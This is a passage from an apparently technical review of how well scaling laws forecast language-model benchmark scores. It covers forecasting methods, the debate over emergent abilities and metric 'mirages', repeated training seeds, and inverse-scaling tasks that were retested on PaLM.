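All these forecasts are for a test format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester measures the model's loss on each answer separately and counts the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. In the usual exam format, the model reads all the options and picks a letter, and small models often guess. The two target models also guessed at first, then improved abruptly after about 70,000 training steps for the smaller one and 20,000 for the larger. The ladder could not be used to predict how scores in this format would develop, so Bhagia and colleagues needed MMLU scores from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training and the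 first quarter of the other's. The resulting forecasts had errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points.

Gadre and colleagues avoided individual benchmarks and forecast the average error rate on 17 of them:

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss on web text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama used about 20 times the compute of the models in the fit, and the forecast of its average had a relative error of 0.05 percent. Luck probably played a part, because leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the error to 10.6 percent.

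Forecasts for individual benchmarks were much less accurate. The forecast error rate on HellaSwag was off by 80 percent for the models trained on C4, 26 percent for RedPajama and 82 percent for RefinedWeb. These are relative errors, so if the true error rate were 30 percent, an 80 percent miss would mean a forecast of 54 or 6 percent.

In the table below, the compute gap for GPT-4 and Llama 3 is relative to the largest of the small models. For the others, it is relative to the combined compute of all the small models.

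| Forecast | Compute gap | Error | Fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | At least 10,000× | No figure, "high accuracy" | Yes, just after the run began |
| GPT-4, HumanEval in six groups | At least 1,000× | No figure, easiest group missed | Yes, before training ended |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | 3,800× | No figure, slightly too low | Not stated |
| 1.4-billion-parameter model, loss | 300× | 0.7% | None described, tested afterwards |
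| 6.9-billion-parameter models, average of 17 benchmarks | 20× | 0.05% to 2.9% | None described, tested afterwards |
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B, eight benchmarks | 31× and 75× | 0.3 to 11.1 points | None described, tested afterwards |

### How many benchmarks scale predictably

Gadre and colleagues had results for 46 benchmarks, not just the 17 in their average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 and plotted each score against the loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved along the expected smooth curve. The other 28 failed in five ways:

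- Inverse: the score got worse as the loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changed direction along the way.
- Noisy: the score improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: the score had no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stayed low and then rose along a sigmoid.

The 39 percent figure depends on judgment, because Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the plots into these categories without stating a numerical cut-off. They also required a curve that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This excludes the breakthrough benchmarks, which follow an S-shaped curve, although Meta and the OLMo team use that shape for their forecasts. With enough data from the rising part of the curve, a forecaster might predict some of these benchmarks well.

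Most of the models were also small, with 95 of the 104 having 411 million parameters or fewer. Models of that size score close to chance on a test such as MMLU, so a flat or noisy plot may reflect the models more than the benchmark. The 46 are also not fully independent, since HellaSwag appears both with and without worked examples in the prompt. The figure is good evidence that irregular scaling is common in a standard test suite, but a poor estimate of how many benchmarks a frontier developer could forecast today.

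The more optimistic studies also have a selection problem. Gadre and colleagues kept a benchmark only if at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. A developer could apply this rule before a large run, so it is a fair one. But it removes the benchmarks that small models cannot do, where a large model's score is most likely to be a surprise. It also doesn't guarantee a smooth trend. CommonsenseQA passed the screen, but Lourie, Hu and Cho found that its trend was nonmonotonic in the same data.

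The other teams narrowed their claims too. OpenAI dropped the 15 hardest coding problems, Meta showed one benchmark, and Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main results because the scores were noisy. Leaving out BoolQ did not make their method look more accurate. The method's forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's BoolQ score was off by only 1.8 percent, even though its first step, predicting the loss, was off by 11.4 percent.

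### When the trend depends on the setup

To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to choose a common text for measuring loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that this choice can reverse the conclusion. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve when loss is measured on unseen C4 text, but the C4 models appear much better when it is measured on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models look better when loss is measured on C4 text, and the C4 models look better when it is measured on code.

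This is probably because C4 is filtered English, so a model trained on it predicts code worse than other models of similar general ability. If such a model matches another model's loss on code, it is probably better at English. Both plots show the same benchmark scores and differ only in the horizontal axis.

This problem largely disappears when the training text stays the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others, who found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer. That makes it safer to compare two designs by their loss. But a researcher can know that two future models will have equal scores without knowing what those scores will be.

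Whether benchmark scores follow a predictable trend also depends on the experimental setup. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's models with a second public set, DataDecide, on their shared benchmarks. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but improved cleanly in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but none in DataDecide, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. MMLU scores improved in both sets, but the trends differed in shape and noise.

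Social IQa was excluded because an early version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct. In a plot of scores against loss, an error like that could easily look like a failure to scale.

### The probability of the wrong options

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and, for each question, calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's result at every stage of scoring.

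Multiple-choice scoring starts with the log-probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, this log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. The next step divides the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, after which only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

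A made-up question with four options shows how this can happen.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Probability of wrong option 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of wrong option 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of wrong option 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns twice the probability to the right answer, which lowers the loss on that answer from 3.5 to 2.8 nats. This would be an improvement under a scaling law for that loss. But the probability of the first wrong option rises fivefold and exceeds that of the right answer, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Perhaps it has learned what kind of answer fits the question but not yet how to identify the correct one.

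Schaeffer and colleagues found that in real models, the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows. But among questions where the right answer has the same probability, the probability of the wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because the result on each question depends on whether the strongest wrong option beats the right answer, and the average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to that. A smoother metric does not solve it either, although some sudden jumps in benchmark scores do come from the choice of metric. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in each option's share of the probability, also lost much of its correlation with compute. In the example above, it worsens from 0.53 to 0.76, where zero is perfect.

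Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave this to later work. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler approach, a single loss for each benchmark that takes the wrong options into account. This loss predicted accuracy better in the second step, with an average error of 2.75 percent against 3.6 percent for the loss on correct answers. But the complete forecasts for MMLU were worse, missing by 9.0 and 10.4 points, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 using the loss on correct answers.

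On average, the first step's errors were about as large as before, but the new loss barely changes as models improve. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the loss is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that gets 83 percent right, so a small error in the first step causes a large error in the predicted score. The explanation for why scores are unpredictable looks sound, but applying it in this test did not make them easier to predict.

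### Forecasting without a fixed formula

If no single curve suits every benchmark, a forecaster can try to learn the curves from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 19.5 million parameters on the records of 144 public runs, each with scores on 66 benchmarks. The network takes the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run, and the probabilities that the unfinished model assigns to a long sample of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual sigmoid.

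Each method had an advantage in the comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The network had the new run's own early scores, while the sigmoid was fitted entirely to earlier runs. A version of the network that used only the scores, without the loss, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement. But early scores were not enough by themselves, since an older program for extending learning curves used the same 20 percent and did only about as well as the sigmoid.

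The network outperformed the sigmoid most on unfamiliar models. These were the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. The sigmoid's error was about four times as large on these models as on new runs of familiar ones. The network also outperformed the sigmoid on 13 benchmarks that Hu and colleagues had excluded from the network's training, even though they had fitted the sigmoid to those benchmarks.

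The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the sigmoid. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the actual scores contained 77.6 percent. BoolQ remained difficult, with an average error of 5.3 points.

Hu and colleagues tested the network on finished public runs and only on benchmarks scored by accuracy, so how well it predicts scores on tasks such as writing code is unknown. More importantly, a developer has to start the expensive run before getting a forecast. The first 20 percent of training for the largest Llama 3 model took about 7.6×10^24 FLOP, or 760 times the largest compute budget in Meta's own small-scale fit. The method can help a developer decide whether to finish a run, but the decision to start it still depends on forecasts from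 smaller models.

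## Emergent abilities: rescoring outputs and repeating training runs

Forecasting is hardest when every small model fails the task. Wei and colleagues collected such cases in 2022 as evidence of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. In their examples, scores stay near chance until models reach some scale, then rise well above chance. Most of the examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems and the model gets no further training.

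The table lists the first model in a family to beat chance on each task. The last column compares its training compute with that of the next smaller model in the same family.

| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3×10^22 | 1.9× |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 | 14× |
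| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.5×10^23 | 43× |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5.6×10^23 | 66× |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 | 9× |

Two members of the team also manually sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of language-model tests. They labeled 25 tasks as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 as emergent only with Google's larger PaLM models. They used no numerical cut-off for "near chance".

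The definition contains two claims, that the change is sharp and that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Either can be true without the other. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, and a share price can drift slowly in a direction nobody foresaw.

The last column of the table weakens the first claim. Gopher's 7.1-billion-parameter model scored at chance on TruthfulQA and its 280-billion-parameter model scored well above chance, but there was no Gopher model in between to show whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily.

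Word in Context is better evidence for the second claim. GPT-3 failed this test even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later passed with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the architectural changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues noted that an ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although both had more parameters and used more compute. The researchers suggested that PaLM's training data and architecture might explain the difference.

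### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

p^L = e^(−L × loss per token)

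The loss per token can fall smoothly with model size while this number stays near zero and then shoots up. For a five-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The second improvement in per-token accuracy is half as large as the first, but it raises the share of fully correct answers by one and a half times as much.

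A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.3 per token gets only 0.24 percent of five-token answers right, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test 78 percent of the time. A researcher who saw that score would conclude that the model cannot do the task at all. Gaps between the sizes of the large models, like those in Wei's examples, also make the jump look sharper.

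Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, so they tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, the models' longer answers improved abruptly with model size. The improvement became gradual when the team rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match.

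Schaeffer et al. (2023) had no access to most other models' outputs, so they checked which BIG-Bench metrics produced the claimed jumps. Only 4 of the 39 metrics showed any of the hand-labeled jumps, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92 percent. That figure is weak evidence by itself because it depends on how many tasks use those two metrics. For a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's outputs, which were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly.

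Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar jump with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if the network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they don't establish whether one did so in any particular language model result.

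Chance could also explain some of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, and anyone who searches that many combinations will probably find a few odd curves. The paper puts the total at about a million combinations, although these numbers multiply to 88,000.

The paper's limitations section says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes its suddenness as contested.

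### Replies to the mirage argument

Some critics reply that users care about whole answers, since a program with one wrong token may not run and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smoother metric does not explain a sudden rise in the metric that people care about. This is a good reason to keep measuring exact match, but the model itself may still have improved gradually. The forecasting problem is also partly solved, since anyone who can predict the accuracy per token can estimate when whole answers will start to come out right.

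A stronger reply is that some jumps remain under other metrics. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and still found jumps. But in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. BLEU also multiplies together the shares of matching word sequences of different lengths, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero, even a perfect three-word answer.

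The original study also contained evidence for each side. On all six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined more closely, the loss on the right answer fell while accuracy was still near chance, as the mirage argument requires. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together up to a certain scale, then separated, and accuracy rose at that point. On these tasks, then, the loss had been falling before the models got any better at telling the right answer from the wrong ones.

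Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar objection to the Brier score, where lower is better. On a four-option test in which each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each letter 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a smooth improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can come entirely from learning to spread probability evenly across the letters.

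Du and colleagues think the published LaMDA scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. This reinterpretation depends on a guess about how the scores were calculated, but it seriously challenges the most direct evidence from BIG-Bench.

### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues also proposed judging emergence by loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the similar Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Another 28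 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

If an ability appears once loss falls below a threshold, it has no fixed size threshold, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more data. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model can reach a loss of 2.2 nats with about 5.6 billion parameters and 112 billion tokens, or with 2 billion parameters and about 575 billion tokens. Both models should then have the ability, and the smaller one would look like an exception on a plot of scores against size.

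The threshold also remained when the metric changed. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did, and the Brier score did not drop below 0.75 until then. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that MMLU and CommonsenseQA still showed emergence with a continuous metric based on probabilities.

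Past the threshold, however, scores rose gradually. A plot with only a few model sizes can make this bend in the curve look like a sudden jump.

The value of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer, because losses on different text are not comparable. The threshold can also differ between models when loss is measured on the same text. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training data, measuring the loss of both on the same set of web pages. The second version started to improve on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first.

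The four benchmarks also aren't four separate confirmations, since two are translations of each other and two are similar exams. Small models may fail such exams partly because they have not learned to answer with a letter, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks are simply harder.

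They also retested three BIG-Bench tasks that the 2022 study had labeled emergent, leaving out a fourth, figure-of-speech detection, because it had too few questions. All three showed a clear bend. This is a useful replication with new models. But they scored these tasks only in the usual way, so it does not settle whether the metric caused the bend.

### Training the same model many times

Almost all of these curves rely on a single training run at each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data.

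In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that generalized well to the longer sums and one that failed. Depending on the seed, a plot of accuracy against model size could show a steady rise or a sudden jump.

Zhao and colleagues counted a run as a success if it got more than 20 percent of the long sums right. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures.

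Training only one model of each size can make a steady rise in the chance of success look like a threshold. For example, if the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing model sizes, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it.

There was also a real threshold, but it came at a smaller model size. One-layer models of any width were perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones. With three layers, highly successful runs suddenly appeared, but most runs still failed, so a plot of single runs would probably have put the minimum size too high.

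The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The two groups therefore did not come from the metric, and a smoother metric does not always remove a jump.

They could not afford to train large language models from scratch 80 times. They instead took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mix of news and MMLU questions. The results for the smaller model depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mix:

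- At 5 percent, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format.
- At 10 percent, one group still scored near zero and the other scored 25 percent or more, where 25 percent is chance.
- Above 20 percent, every run scored around chance or better.

The larger model did this consistently with 10 percent MMLU questions. At 10 percent, the smaller model's runs also split into two groups when measured by loss on the MMLU answers, but formed a single smooth group when measured by loss on the training text.

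MMLU was one of the original examples of emergence, so this is a partial retest. But much of the "success" here is giving a valid letter, so the result is better evidence about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge. Restarting two layers of a trained model also probably produces different variation from retraining the whole model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a related explanation for the original jumps, that larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions.

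In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, the correct one for English and a simpler one based on word order. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Larger models were more likely to follow one rule consistently, but which rule they learned could still depend on the random seed.

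All of these models are small, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see whether its abilities vary in the same way. If they do, forecasters would have to predict both the probability that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded, which could explain some U-shaped curves.

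### Predicting the jump

If small models score zero only because the test is too coarse, a finer test should produce scores that forecasters can extrapolate. Hu and colleagues had models answer each question until they got it right, up to 100,000 times. One success in 20,000 attempts gives an estimated pass rate of 0.005 percent. Under the mirage argument's formula, log(−log(pass rate)) should fall linearly with the logarithm of model size.

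They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried fitting one curve to the whole benchmark and fitting a separate curve to each question. The per-question method also used the loss on the right answers to help with hard questions.

| Benchmark and training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
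|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and other text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and other text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the first forecast, which had a relative error of only 0.05 percent. The error for Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, was 19 percent. Even this is impressive for a pass rate that an ordinary test would record as zero. But the forecasts extended to only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and none of the pass rates had yet risen far. The forecasts show that progress before a jump can be measured, but they don't show that anyone can predict where the jump will end.

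The method worked less well on eight tasks in which models must pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, the pass rate accelerated faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterward but not predict them. The other three were too hard for the smallest models, even with 100,000 attempts.

They proved that multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula. The easy steps improve first, then the hardest one limits the whole answer, so progress slows. Acceleration could arise if a model has two methods of solving a problem and the one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. This explanation fits the curves, but each task had only 20 questions and nobody looked inside the models for the two methods.

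These results nearly reverse the labels Wei and colleagues assigned in 2022. They had labeled Emoji Movie as emergent, but it roughly followed the ordinary formula. They had labeled the pattern tasks, which BIG-Bench treats as one task, as smoothly increasing. The two studies used very different model sizes, so each description could be right for the sizes it covered. But labels based on how a curve looks are a poor guide to which abilities are predictable.

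Repeated sampling does not help with multiple-choice tests, where guessing already gives a pass rate of 25 percent, but Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning does. When they trained small models further on examples of the task, the models began to beat chance at a higher loss than with prompting alone, and more examples raised that loss further. The team fitted a curve relating this loss to the number of examples and extrapolated it back to the handful that fit in a prompt.

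They predicted the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would start to improve, using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true point. They then left out the later versions to see how early the method would have worked. It gave successful forecasts 4.3 times ahead in compute for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

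A forecast counted as successful if it missed by less than 0.1 nats, which is a generous margin. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering a compute-optimal model's loss by 0.1 nats from its value at 10^22 FLOP takes about eight times as much compute. Some forecasts were well within the margin, but a forecast could have passed even if its error was equivalent to a larger increase in compute than the one it extrapolated over.

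Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 models would start solving APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also covers forecasts based on scores from related tasks and concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

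### Which claim survived

The claim that abilities emerge sharply holds only in a weaker form. For arithmetic and other tasks scored by exact match, the metric explains much of the jump. On MMLU and a few other benchmarks, models stay at chance until their loss is low enough, even with continuous metrics, but then improve gradually. The sharpest remaining differences are between training runs of the same small model, where one run may learn a rule that another does not.

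The claim of unpredictability has held up better. Chance-level scores on an ordinary test still don't show when a model will improve. Repeated sampling and fine-tuning can help predict some improvements, but only across small increases in compute. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute when it scored above chance on the Word in Context test. That multiple is nearly twice the largest covered by a successful forecast.

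## Inverse scaling: the same tasks on larger and newer models

Forecasts can also fail in the other direction, when a larger model does worse than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022 to find such cases, and the contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organizers then tested the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not tailor their questions to one model family. Paid workers also answered a sample of questions from each winning task, and they agreed with the official answers at least 98 percent of the time.

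The eleven winners each received a third prize of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, largely because the tasks did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in practice.

A contest like this selects for tasks on which performance falls as models get larger. Testing on held-out model families guards against flukes in any one family, but because the contest kept only the 11 most striking of 99 entries, some of the trends will probably weaken on new models.

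### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four reasons why a larger model might do worse. The first is a strong prior, which leads the model to repeat memorized text instead of following the prompt. In Memo Trap, the model must complete the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to finish with "fonder".

Another cause is imitation of mistakes in the training text. In one example from the Modus Tollens task, the model is told that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It must then say whether it follows that John has no pet. It does follow, but people often get this kind of inference wrong, and a model that predicts human text well may learn to make the same error. Most model families went from nearly 100 percent accuracy to nearly 0 as model size increased, but the right answer to every question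 is "yes", so the drop could reflect a change in their default answer more than a change in their logic.

A third cause is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. NeQA inserts the word "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of what?" Small models guess, while larger ones can answer the original question but miss the negation, so they confidently choose "dog".

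The last is a set of worked examples that are correct but misleading. Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten examples, the good bets win and the bad ones lose, but the final question breaks this pattern. For instance, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so he was wrong to take it, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcome will answer that he was right.

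### Five times the compute

Jason Wei and three colleagues gave the same prompts to Google's PaLM models. The largest was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla, which had used the most in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* gives these results for models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scores are percentages, except for Prompt Injection, which is measured by loss, where lower is better.

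| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | PaLM results, smallest to largest | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Strong prior | 93, 73, 77, 83 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase differently | Strong prior | 55, 34, 31, 40 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Strong prior | 72, 65, 57, 44 | Inverse |
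| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying the command in it | Strong prior | 0.3, 1.8, 2.2, 1.7 | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid inference | Unwanted imitation | 100, 0, 58, 76 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor task | 5, 0, 0, 0 | Inverse |
| NeQA | Answer a negated question | Distractor task | 44, 46, 29, 40 | U-shaped |
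| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | 41, 38, 27, 60 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Distractor task | 50, 50, 36, 37 | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Misleading examples | 47, 20, 45, 88 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation without copying the last answer | Misleading examples | 22, 40, 45, 91 | Improving |

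By the published labels, four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, six became U-shaped and one improved throughout. Most of the original downward trends therefore did not hold when extrapolated to larger models.

But "U-shaped" overstates the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues object that the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The same is true of Modus Tollens. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options.

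The labels are also inconsistent. Prompt Injection is labeled inverse, even though its loss rose and then partly fell back, matching the decline and partial recovery in performance on Memo Trap. With only four model sizes, most of these changes in direction depend on one or two measurements.

The paper's revisions show how much one number can matter. The second version reported that only two of the four first-round tasks were U-shaped, because Wei had accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter results for NeQA and Hindsight Neglect. The swap would have made NeQA's scores end in a steady decline of 46, 45, 40, whereas the correct scores fall and then rise, ending 46, 29, 40. The third version raised the count of U-shaped tasks to three.

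The fourth version added the second-round tasks and reported that ten of the eleven tasks, all but Redefine, were no longer inverse when the prompt contained one worked example. A later version traced the exception to an error in the contest's released dataset and reported that Redefine became U-shaped too. The Redefine scores in the table predate this correction. The main count, without the worked example, was still four, six and one when *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* appeared at a conference in December 2023.

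### The distractor-task account

Wei's team suggested that all these tasks combine a true task with an easier distractor. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do the distractor, which leads it to the wrong answer. A large model can tell the two apart and does the true task. Scores would then follow a U-shaped curve as model size increases, so a falling score can be a sign of growing ability.

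The team called this explanation speculative and did not test it. It fits Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect well. If it were right, though, small models should score near chance, and the smallest PaLM model got 93 percent on Resisting Correction and 72 percent on Redefine. Small models seem to do the true task already on these two, perhaps because copying from the prompt is easy and they have little memorized knowledge to interfere.

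The account also does not predict how large a model must be before performance starts to improve. Two of the four tasks that McKenzie and colleagues had attributed to distractors still showed inverse scaling at 540 billion parameters, but a defender of the account can always reply that the model is not yet large enough.

### One example, or a few lines of reasoning

Changing the prompt can alter the trend as much as changing the model. Adding one worked example raised the largest PaLM model's score from 60 to 74 percent on Sig Figs and from 40 to 58 percent on Memo Trap. On Pattern Match Suppression, it raised the score from nearly 0 to 24 percent, which made the curve U-shaped but is still far worse than guessing. On Modus Tollens, it lowered the score from 76 to 51 percent.

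Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering helped more. Wei's team tried this on the four first-round tasks and compared it with same-format prompts that asked only for the answer. The table shows accuracy for the 8-, 62- and 540-billion-parameter models.

| Task | Answer alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 22, 33, 100 | 65, 99, 100 |
| Resisting Correction (first-round version) | 86, 81, 100 | 97, 92, 100 |
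| NeQA | 54, 23, 60 | 49, 68, 85 |
| Redefine (first-round version) | 51, 52, 45 | 85, 94, 94 |

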